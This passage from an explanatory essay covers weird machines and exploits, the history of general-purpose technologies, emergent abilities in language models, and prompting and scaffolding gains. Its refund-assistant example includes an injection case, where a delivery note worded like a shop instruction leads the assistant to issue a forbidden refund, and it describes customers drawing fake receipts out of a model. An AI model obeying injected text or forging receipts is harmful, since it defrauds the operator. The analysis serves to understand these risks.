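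Such constructions can take years to find. Whether any game that people really play is undecidable had been an open question for about a decade before the Magic result. A construction for Riftbound, a card game released in China in August 2025, came much sooner. By October 2026, *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (Dalaklis and Fields, 2026) had described universal Turing machines built from the game's pool of just under 1,000 cards. The result is weaker than the one for Magic because the player has to follow a prescribed strategy and the opponent must not interfere. Other players caught an error in an early version.

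The catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists dozens more cases, including PowerPoint slides, musical notation and CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. CSS could already run a Turing-complete pattern as long as somebody kept clicking the mouse to advance it. As of February 2026, Chrome apparently no longer requires the clicks, and somebody has built an x86 processor in CSS. A browser update would have made an earlier assessment of what CSS could do out of date, without any change to the web page.

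The catalogue also makes the broader claim that almost any sufficiently complex system may be Turing-complete unless its designers took care to prevent it. The catalogue is weak evidence for this claim, because people seldom publish failed attempts to find a computer in a system. Some systems do have limits. For example, arithmetic is Turing-complete with both addition and multiplication, but not with addition alone. The image format JPEG XL can run Turing-complete patterns in principle, but it seems to divide images into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely restricts what the patterns can compute.

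### Weird machines

In computer security, an exploit is an input that makes a program break a rule it was supposed to enforce. Hackers had long thought of writing exploits as a kind of programming, in which the attacker combines small operations that a program's features and bugs make possible, such as reading or writing one word of memory. Bangert and colleagues credit Bratus and co-authors with the term "weird machine" for the unplanned computer these operations form. *What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list at Dartmouth College, includes examples built from the data that operating systems use to load programs and handle errors.

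Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defined the idea in 2017. It describes the program that the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them on each input. Real software imitates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can be in many states that the developer never considered. Dullien divides the computer's states into three groups. Sane states correspond to a state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur partway through a step and always lead to a sane state, whatever the input. All others are weird states, which have no meaning in the intended machine.

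A bug or hardware fault can put a computer into a weird state, in which the program keeps applying its ordinary steps to memory contents they were never meant to handle. Each further input then works as an instruction to a second computer that nobody designed. Nobody knows in advance how many states this second computer has or how powerful it is, and an attacker has to study the program to learn what each instruction does.

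Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the secret back. The security rule is that an attacker can't do better than guessing, so the chance of getting somebody else's secret with $n$ attempts is at most

$$\frac{n}{2^{32}},$$

which is about 0.023% for a million attempts. He wrote the server in two ways. One version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry also stores the location of the next one. He then supposed that an attacker could pause the program once and flip any single bit of its memory outside the registers.

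The attacker can break the version with linked lists. Changing one bit in a stored memory address makes the program read the wrong part of memory as if it were an entry, and the attacker can then finish the attack with ordinary requests. The array version is safe. Dullien proved that flipping a bit helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra attempts would, assuming the array version is secure when nobody tampers with its memory. Both versions meet the same specification, and a tester sending ordinary requests would see no difference except speed.

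Dullien warns that even experts routinely misjudge which flaws attackers can exploit. He also rejects Turing completeness as the test of a successful exploit, because attackers need to break a security rule, which may not require a general computer. Bratus and Bangert (2013), in *Page Fault Liberation Army*, also wanted a finer scale than Turing completeness. What someone can do with an unplanned computer depends on what it has access to. A Turing-complete style sheet can compute prime numbers, but that doesn't let it read a customer's bank statement.

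Dullien's definition is narrower than everyday use of the term because it requires something to push the computer off its intended path. The mov program, the page-fault computer and the Magic deck fall outside it, since nothing goes wrong in them and the surprise comes entirely from combining parts that work.

### Keeping inputs simple

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is the design advice that follows from Bratus and Bangert's slogan "Any input is a program". Developers should define exactly which inputs are valid in a formal grammar, and check each input against the whole grammar before any other part of the program acts on it. The grammar should be regular or context-free, so that it is simple enough to check fully. A checker for a regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory. For example, a checker for an eight-digit order number only has to count to eight and reject anything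 that isn't a digit. Context-free languages allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, so the checker also needs a stack to track what is still open. With more complicated formats, a checker that is too weak will mishandle some inputs, and a weird machine may form there.

The idea has worked best in compilers, whose developers have long generated the input-checking code from a written grammar. In 2013, Bangert and colleagues thought that the practice was confined to fields close to programming-language research, and that engineers seldom thought of network packets or documents this way. Languages that are deliberately not Turing-complete also have practical benefits, because developers can prove that every program in such a language finishes and uses bounded resources. These limits are hard to keep, however. SQL's restrictions let a database safely replace a query with a faster equivalent,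 but some extensions have made SQL Turing-complete.

The advice works for the refund assistant's order number but not for its chat box. The chat box accepts any text of up to 500 characters, which is a regular language, and its checker is about as simple as a checker can be, so the shop already follows the rule as written. But every message within the limit is then valid, including a request for a fake receipt. LangSec deals with malformed or overcomplicated inputs, whereas the shop's operator is worried about what users request in well-formed messages.

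### Where the comparison with general models holds

These cases matter for general models because they show that checking each part of a system does not establish what the whole can do. Suppose the shop's order tool returns the full order record, including the customer's delivery note. This tool and the payment tool can both meet their specifications, but a customer who writes a delivery note that looks like an instruction from the shop may still get a refund that the policy forbids. This can happen because the note reaches a component that can issue payments. The operator would not find the problem by testing each tool separately.

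The comparison is much weaker for the model itself. Dullien's definition needs an intended machine, and the only one anyone wrote for a general model is the arithmetic that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. When the model writes a fake receipt, the computer has done that arithmetic correctly and has entered no weird state. The refund service does have something like an intended machine, with states such as "waiting for an order number" and "refund paid". But to apply Dullien's categories, the operator would need a rule that assigns every possible conversation to one of those states, and free conversation provides no such rule.

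A weird machine is also exact. Dolan's comparison gives the right answer every time, so a simulation can run for millions of steps without drifting. A model's ability is a rate of success under stated conditions. If a model does each step of a long task correctly 99.9% of the time and never catches its errors, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

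Because the Magic construction is exact, one error could invalidate the whole result, whereas one failure by a model hardly changes an estimate based on hundreds of attempts. Churchill and colleagues could prove their theorem, but nobody can prove in the same way that a model can write convincing receipts. A tester has to collect receipts and see how many fool the shop's staff.

Someone who computes with mov has to supply the program, as in the universality proofs for prompted models, while a general model's skill at writing receipts comes from its training. A person can work out on paper, from a processor's instruction set, whether it can compare two numbers with mov, but no one can yet work out from a model's design alone how good its receipts will be.

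*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* treats our surprise at these finds as evidence of how poorly we understand computers, security and AI. Its examples support this for computers and security, but it makes no argument about AI models specifically. The most useful lesson for models may be that not having found an ability is weak evidence that it is absent. Speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them, existed for decades in closely studied chips before researchers realized that attackers could program it. Somebody had to work out how to do that, whereas a customer may be able to bring out an undiscovered ability in a general model just by asking.

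## How the uses of earlier general-purpose technologies were found

Most unplanned uses of a technology are found in a more ordinary way than the computers hidden in mov instructions and card games. Somebody with a practical problem tries a tool that others built and finds that it helps. Economists have studied this in steam power, electricity and semiconductors, and many people now put language models in the same class. This history may suggest how long new uses keep appearing and who finds them. Whether it also tells us about abilities hidden inside a model depends on what people discovered in each case.

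### Makers and users who wait for each other

Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, or GPTs. (The GPT in GPT-3 is unrelated and stands for "generative pretrained transformer".) *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) gives three criteria: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes its users' own inventive work more productive. A cheaper source of heat might meet only the first two. Electric motors also met the third, because they let factory owners design better factories.

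In their model, the maker of the technology chooses its quality $z$, and each user industry chooses how much to invest in its own related inventions, $T$. If $v(z, T)$ is the value the industry gets, the central assumption is

$$\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial z\, \partial T} > 0,$$

which means that a better technology raises the payoff from inventing around it, and more invention by users raises the payoff from improving the technology.

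In an invented example, a better motor is worth $2 million to an industry that keeps its old machines, redesigned machines are worth $2 million with the old motor, and the two together are worth $10 million. Developing the motor costs its maker $12 million, and redesigning the machines costs each industry $4 million. The maker and each industry that uses the better motor split the total value evenly. If there are three industries and everybody acts, the maker collects $15 million and each industry keeps $5 million, so everybody gains. But an industry that redesigns its machines while the motor stays the same loses money, as does a maker who improves the motor while the machines stay the same, so each side acts only if it expects the other to.

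The industries also depend on one another. If only two redesigned, the maker would collect $10 million and would not develop the motor, so the third industry's decision to redesign benefits the other two. If redesigning cost $6 million, no industry would do it for a $5 million share, even though four industries and the maker would together gain $4 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary sales between makers and users tend to produce too little innovation too late, and that both sides innovate more slowly when they cannot forecast what the other will invent.

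Makers of a general-purpose technology have trouble forecasting its uses because much of the relevant knowledge lies with other people. The value of a better motor, for example, depends on machines that printers, weavers and locomotive builders haven't designed yet. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a survey of major inventions, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argues that "ignorance" describes the makers' position better than "uncertainty", because they had no useful probabilities. Inventors usually set out to solve one narrow problem, and for a long time people regarded the steam engine only as a pump for flooded mines. Inventors also tended to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where nobody could run a wire, such as to ships, and did not think of broadcasting.

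### The laser and the telephone company

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser at Hughes Research Laboratories on 16 May 1960 (*Charles Townes shines a light*, Cosmos). Irnee D'Haenens, a scientist at Hughes, called it "a solution looking for a problem", partly as a joke, according to Hecht's *How the Laser Found Problems to Solve*.

Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered to communications. Rosenberg contrasts this with the later growth in telephone capacity. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fiber-optic cable, which carried laser light through glass, opened in 1988 with room for 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly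 1.5 million.

The lawyers' judgment was more reasonable than the story suggests. Optical fiber existed in the early 1960s, but nobody could yet make it good enough to carry telephone calls, and a laser was no use to a telephone company without such fiber. To see the laser's value, the lawyers would have had to foresee a second invention. Other uses needed much less further invention. According to the history magazine Invention & Technology, a ruby laser destroyed a tumor on a patient's retina at a New York hospital in December 1961, about 19 months after Maiman's demonstration.

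### Motors in the factory

A factory in the 1880s ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and the machines had to stand in rows along them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces what happened when electric motors arrived.

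Factory owners first used electric motors around 1883, and for about a decade most put a large motor where the steam engine had been. In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske proposed large motors that would turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, instead proposed seventeen motors of 65 horsepower, mounted on the ceiling, each driving its own group of machines. The mill chose his bid although it was the most expensive.

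A few manufacturers then went further and gave each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor. But power was a small part of manufacturing costs, and the main gain turned out to come from the layout. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, move them easily, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. At a meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those disappointed with unit drive may have been less likely to report their results.

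An engineer at an electrical equipment maker admitted that his company had sold motors by promising lower coal bills, and that customers then found other savings it had not promised. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, the users had done part of the inventing.

Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, and about 78 percent in 1929. Farsighted engineers had already pictured how electricity would transform factories and homes by the turn of the century (David 1990), so the delay was not mainly due to a lack of imagination. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to older factories that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper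 until after about 1914.

Manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades below 1 percent. David and Wright do not credit electricity alone, since mass immigration from Europe had ended, wages had risen sharply, and firms were reorganizing their workforces. The effect is also hard to check factory by factory. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports that the original census records of individual factories no longer exist, so it uses state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926.

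### A flu drug that eased Parkinson's disease

American regulators approved du Pont's drug amantadine in 1966 to prevent a type of influenza. In 1968 a 58-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease took it to prevent flu and told her doctor, Robert Schwab, that her Parkinson's symptoms had improved. Schwab and his colleagues gave it to 163 patients and published their results in 1969. *Moving to a non-dopaminergic approach for the treatment of OFF fluctuations*, a review of Parkinson's treatments, describes the discovery as accidental and dates the approval for Parkinson's to 1973.

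Two thirds of Schwab's patients improved on amantadine, according to *L-DOPA-therapy in Parkinson's disease*. *Medical Management of Parkinson's Disease* puts the figure for the first trials at about half and adds that the benefit was usually brief. Researchers took three decades to establish that the drug blocks the NMDA receptor in the brain. In 2001 a Cochrane review of the trial evidence found that most of the support came from studies without a control group and that the six controlled trials did not settle whether the drug worked. A patient's report started the search but could not establish how reliable the effect was.

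### A new use and a new capability

These cases differ in whether somebody could have worked out from existing measurements that the technology would do the new job, and that difference matters for AI.

The laser's relevant properties were largely known before it was used for long-distance telephony. Physicists knew that it gave a narrow beam of nearly a single wavelength, and Einstein had worked out the underlying physics in 1916. Given a sufficiently clear glass fiber, an engineer could calculate how far the light would carry. The electric motor was similar. Everybody knew that it could turn a shaft at the end of a wire, but owners still had to learn what a factory could look like without line shafts.

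Amantadine's makers, by contrast, had tested it against influenza, and those tests had nothing to do with stiffness or tremor. Nobody had measured the drug's effect on movement, so that effect was a new capability in the sense that matters here. Many cases fall between these two. Doctors introduced beta-blockers for irregular heartbeat and chest pain, and Rosenberg reports that the drugs were later used for more than 20 conditions, including bleeding in the gut and alcoholism. Doctors knew which receptors the drugs blocked, but they had to treat patients to learn what blocking them would do for each disease.

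Some discoveries about AI are new uses. The universal computer that Schuurmans and colleagues built around Gemini is one, because they derived it from rules they had already checked. Dolan's mov program is another new use. If a shop knows how accurately a model sorts refund requests and connects it to a new complaints inbox, it has also found a new use, provided the complaints resemble the messages the model was tested on.

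Like amantadine's effects, GPT-3's performance on invented word puzzles could not be calculated in advance, so Brown and colleagues had to run the test. The same is true of the refund assistant's fake receipts.

The distinction is less reassuring for general models than for lasers. An engineer can calculate how a known laser will behave in a new kind of glass. Nobody has a comparable theory for using a model's score on refund messages to predict how well it will read a letter from a customer's lawyer. Putting a model to a new use therefore often means testing an unmeasured capability, and the operator may not realize that customers are doing this.

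The cases also differ in what changed between the invention and its later use. Much of the delay in using lasers for telephony was spent on engineering, which greatly improved both lasers and fibers. Amantadine was the same molecule when Schwab's patient took it in 1968 as when regulators approved it two years earlier. A model with fixed weights is more like amantadine. If a customer gets a convincing receipt from it a year after release with only a typed request, the weights supported that ability from the first day. If the customer also needed a new scaffold, the ability came partly from the scaffold, as cheap telephone calls came partly from better glass.

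### Whether language models belong on the list

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues tested whether language models meet the economists' criteria, focusing on how widely the models could be used. Human raters and GPT-4 judged, for the tasks that make up American jobs, whether a model could at least halve the time each one takes without lowering its quality. They estimated that a model alone could do this for about 15 percent of all tasks, and that software built around models could raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent. Such software is the sort of complementary invention Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind. But the figures are judgments about what could happen, made before most of the software existed, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other criteria were harder to evaluate at that stage.

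Better evidence on the third criterion would come from tracing particular applications back to whoever thought of them, as Devine did for unit drive. Records of what people ask chat assistants to do are much larger than anything historians of electrification have, but a count of requests by topic does not show whether a customer invented a use or copied it from the developer's advertising.

*Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) disputes that language models are a general-purpose technology. It applies a stricter definition by Lipsey and Carlaw, which requires a single recognizable technology with wide use, many different uses and large spillovers. The paper argues that language models are not one generic technology, that most economic activities did not use them, and that they depend on scarce chips and specialized staff. The argument about limited use is much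 weaker now than it was in 2023. Dependence on scarce resources also seems a weak objection, because electric motors depended on power stations and cheap current, which took decades to spread. Whether language models count as one technology is harder to settle, since products combine them with search tools, filters and other software.

David and Wright had a different worry, that the concept might be "getting out of hand" because economists had put so many inventions on the list of general-purpose technologies, from waterwheels to flexible manufacturing. If so, calling language models a general-purpose technology predicts little about them, and it would be better to ask directly whether users are inventing things that make the models more valuable.

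### How far the history can be pushed

The cases suggest that important uses often arrive late and that people outside the original project find many of them. A patient noticed amantadine's effect, and factory owners worked out much of what motors were good for. Both patterns have exceptions, since surgeons took up the laser within two years and Paine worked for a company that made motors. Finding uses for language models should not be expected to take 40 years, because a customer can try a new request in seconds and post it online for others, whereas replacing a factory is slow.

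Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose many of the century's most important innovations. He adds that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A sample of successes can show that makers miss uses, but it can't show how often a technology has a valuable use that its makers missed. Measuring that would require following a set of inventions chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those for which nobody ever found a second use.

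History is even less useful for estimating how much ability remains unfound in a particular model. The rate at which people report new abilities depends on how many are looking and what they try, as well as on what the model can do. If reports about the refund assistant stopped, its customers might have found everything within their reach, or they might only have stopped experimenting. Similarly, people cannot tell from the 20 or so known uses of beta-blockers how many more exist, or how many uses of aspirin remain unfound. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they established that it reduces heart attacks.

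## Whether abilities can be predicted from the size of a model

Developers can't foresee every use that customers will find for a model, but before training starts they know how many parameters it will have and how much text and computing power they will use to train it. If those numbers determined the model's abilities, developers could predict those abilities before anyone discovered them.

Part of a model's performance can be predicted from its size. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions. But individual skills need not follow this curve, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Versions of GPT-3 with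 fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. One is telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of this, and the paper that introduced GPT-3 suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion parameters and broadly the same design, later did better than chance, so the design was not the cause.

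### The objection about scoring

Wei and colleagues noted that scoring might explain some of the jumps, since a test that accepts only a perfect answer hides partial progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this was the main explanation. If a model gets each digit of a 10-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is $p^{10}$.

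| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The first two columns change gradually, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 50 questions, a model that gets 0.6% of them right will score exactly zero about three times in four. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that digits are not really independent, but the approximation matched the published curves well.

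They then tested real models. When they scored the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give full credit or none.

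Smooth measures make some abilities easier to forecast. Anyone who knows the trend in accuracy per digit can work out roughly when 10-digit answers will become usable. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the forecaster must already have thought of the task and must know which smooth measure leads to the result that matters. It suggests that the focus on smooth measures may be hindsight bias, because researchers identify them after seeing the jump in ability. People also usually care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a refund sent to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong person.

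Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted right answers or used the probability the model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside networks, attributes some reported jumps to scoring but cites several later studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold. So a jump in a published graph is weak evidence by itself of a sudden gain in ability,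 but scoring doesn't explain every jump.

### Training the same model many times

Most studies of scale plot one trained model at each size, because training is expensive, so they don't show how much results vary by chance. Every run begins from random weights and sees its examples in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the seed matters by training small transformers from scratch on addition, with 200 seeds at each size. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems used 40-digit numbers.

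At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size, but the average and the share of runs that got more than 20% right rose much more gradually. The two groups also appeared when the researchers used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. There was also a minimum size. Networks with one layer never learned the longer additions, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

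Suppose a training run has a 40% chance of producing some ability at one model size and a 60% chance at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size will see the ability appear at the larger size $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time and seem to disappear $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. Otherwise, both models will have it or neither will. A graph with one model per size can therefore show the ability appearing or disappearing when its chance has only risen from 40% to 60%.

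Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train large language models hundreds of times, so they continued training two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They first replaced each model's final attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion model needed much less MMLU data to reach that point.

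This is a modest ability, since guessing among four options gives 25%. The 80 models also shared most of their original weights, a problem that an experiment on grammar avoided by training networks from scratch. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one. Of the 80 six-layer networks, each trained from a different random seed, most learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, while some learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

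The ordinary training loss did not reveal these splits. In the Qwen experiment, it formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, even where MMLU performance fell into clusters. A developer who trains once may therefore reach the predicted loss and still not know whether the model is in the upper or lower group for a particular skill. A second developer who followed the same recipe could not count on getting the same skills. Nobody has trained a frontier model enough times to know how large this effect is at that scale, and Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs became the norm as models grew. The uncertainty may mostly concern skills that a model of a given size can barely learn.

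### What a model learns when an ability appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of the jumps in ability by studying Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size with different random seeds. In one task the model read the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some runs of the smaller models never learned this. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, though at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

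The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The copies are mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so a steep climb within that interval would also look like a jump. At the same time, there were changes in some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Before the jump, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the preceding token and the other to the token to copy.

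To test whether these patterns caused the leap, the researchers imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy on the earlier one, leaving its other weights unchanged. This closed most of the performance gap between the two copies. They got similar results on three more tasks, including one that requires the model to work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

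They then built artificial tasks to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one, each output bit depended on three particular bits of a 16-bit string, and transformers could learn it. With 32-bit strings, the transformers almost never succeeded within 10,000 steps, except on the simplest patterns. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right places, learning became almost immediate. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why a larger model is more likely to gain an ability, even though its size doesn't determine when. But the Pythia models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for larger models and more sophisticated skills.

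### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

Imposing later attention patterns on an earlier model gives it something it had not yet learned, so the experiment does not reveal a latent capability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, came closer to showing one. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red shapes, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced them almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did.

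The researchers also tried two unusual methods on copies of the model saved during training. One added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as blue, in the model's internal activations. The other used a prompt that asked for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods worked from about 6,000 steps in all five runs, but not earlier, which suggests that they brought out a skill the model already had instead of supplying it. A tester who used only normal prompts would have missed the skill for about 2,000 steps, and indefinitely in some runs.

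Park and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. From around 500,000 steps, their model could produce women wearing hats if they adjusted its activations, but after 2 million steps it still did not do so when prompted. They suggested that generative models in general may acquire hidden abilities suddenly, but most of their data was artificial and the concepts were simple.

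For a service, it matters which method brings the skill out, because customers can't adjust the activations of a model behind a chat window but can exaggerate a request. Adjusting activations shows what the weights support, but only success with an exaggerated prompt suggests that a customer might bring the skill out.

### Forecasts from inside a model and from broad scores

If an ability has an internal forerunner, a developer who watches for it could get some warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on the ability to continue a repeated sequence. That ability relies on an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The forerunner is another head that attends to the preceding token, which usually forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. All gained the ability,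 after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps, and the forerunner appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. Forecast windows 300 steps wide included the step at which the ability appeared in all 15 held-out runs. A rule based on the loss predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability just as well, but it gave only 50 steps' warning.

The forerunner can appear without the ability it is meant to predict. Howe built an artificial language in which looking at the preceding token was useful for its own sake, and trained ten models that could not gain the copying ability. A rule based on the forerunner alone wrongly predicted copying in all ten. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying itself, did not predict it in any of them. The forerunner also came before copying in the public Pythia and OLMo models. But this is a single-author preprint about one well-understood ability. The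 method needs a known forerunner, and nobody has identified one for writing a persuasive legal threat.

Another way to predict a model's abilities is from its broad scores, because models that do well on some tests tend to do well on others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks. Three underlying factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, though the statistical model fitted somewhat poorly with so few systems. Scores on individual tasks were less closely related. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, at which one score accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. Model size (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning, accounting for about half and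 a quarter of the variation, respectively.

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asks whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure, which social scientists call construct validity. Size affects scores so strongly that the "abilities" found by earlier statistical methods often reflected the number of parameters. To separate size from ability, Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error, and fitted it to results from a public leaderboard. It predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than an earlier method based on scaling laws.

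That is useful for tasks that somebody has already turned into a test. The refund assistant's operator could score several models on the shop's own cases, relate the results to the models' broad scores, and make a reasonable guess at how well the next model will apply the policy. To predict how well the next model could write fake receipts, the operator would first have to collect and grade fake receipts from several models, and would do that only after suspecting that a model could write them.

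## How much prompts and scaffolds add to a model that does not change

A model's score on a task depends partly on how testers word the prompt and what software they put around the model. Forecasts based on a model's size or its broad scores leave this out, because they treat its skill at the task as one number. Researchers can measure the effect by keeping the weights fixed and changing the prompt and software. If a new prompt raises a score several-fold, the same weights could already produce the higher score, and earlier tests underestimated the model.

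### One added sentence

A customer buys three mugs at 12 euros each, gets 10% off the order, and returns one mug. A model that answers at once has to produce the refund, "10.80", as its next few tokens. If it first writes that the mugs cost 36 euros, that the discount leaves 32.40, and that a third of this is 10.80, each step becomes part of the input for the next. The written steps serve as working memory, as they do in the network that Qiu and colleagues designed by hand.

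Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in the prompt and varied whether the solutions showed the steps or only the answers. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them with answer-only examples and 56.9% when the examples also included the steps. Small models gained little or nothing.

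Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without any examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. A model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simpler word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. An irrelevant sentence in the same place did not help. Testing this model only with plain questions would have given about a quarter of the score it could reach.

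Developers have since built much of this gain into the weights by training many models, largely with reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers get the benefit without having to ask for it. Adding the sentence to a prompt for such a model should help little, because the model already writes out its reasoning.

Removing the reasoning doesn't always lower performance, either. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switched it off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave the model 45 hard programming tasks under three scaffolds. The pass rate fell by 11 points under one scaffold and rose by 2 to 3 points under the other two. Even the 11-point drop may be partly chance, since it amounts to only five tasks. The switch may have made so little difference because a model that works through a task in many steps can also reason in the text it writes between them.

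### What a finished model can gain

Chain-of-thought prompting is one of many techniques that Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call post-training enhancements. These improve a model after its developer has finished the expensive pretraining. Davidson and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or a web browser.
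- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one.
- Data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning.

Five extra points may be a large gain on one test and a small one on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each gain into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model:

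$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

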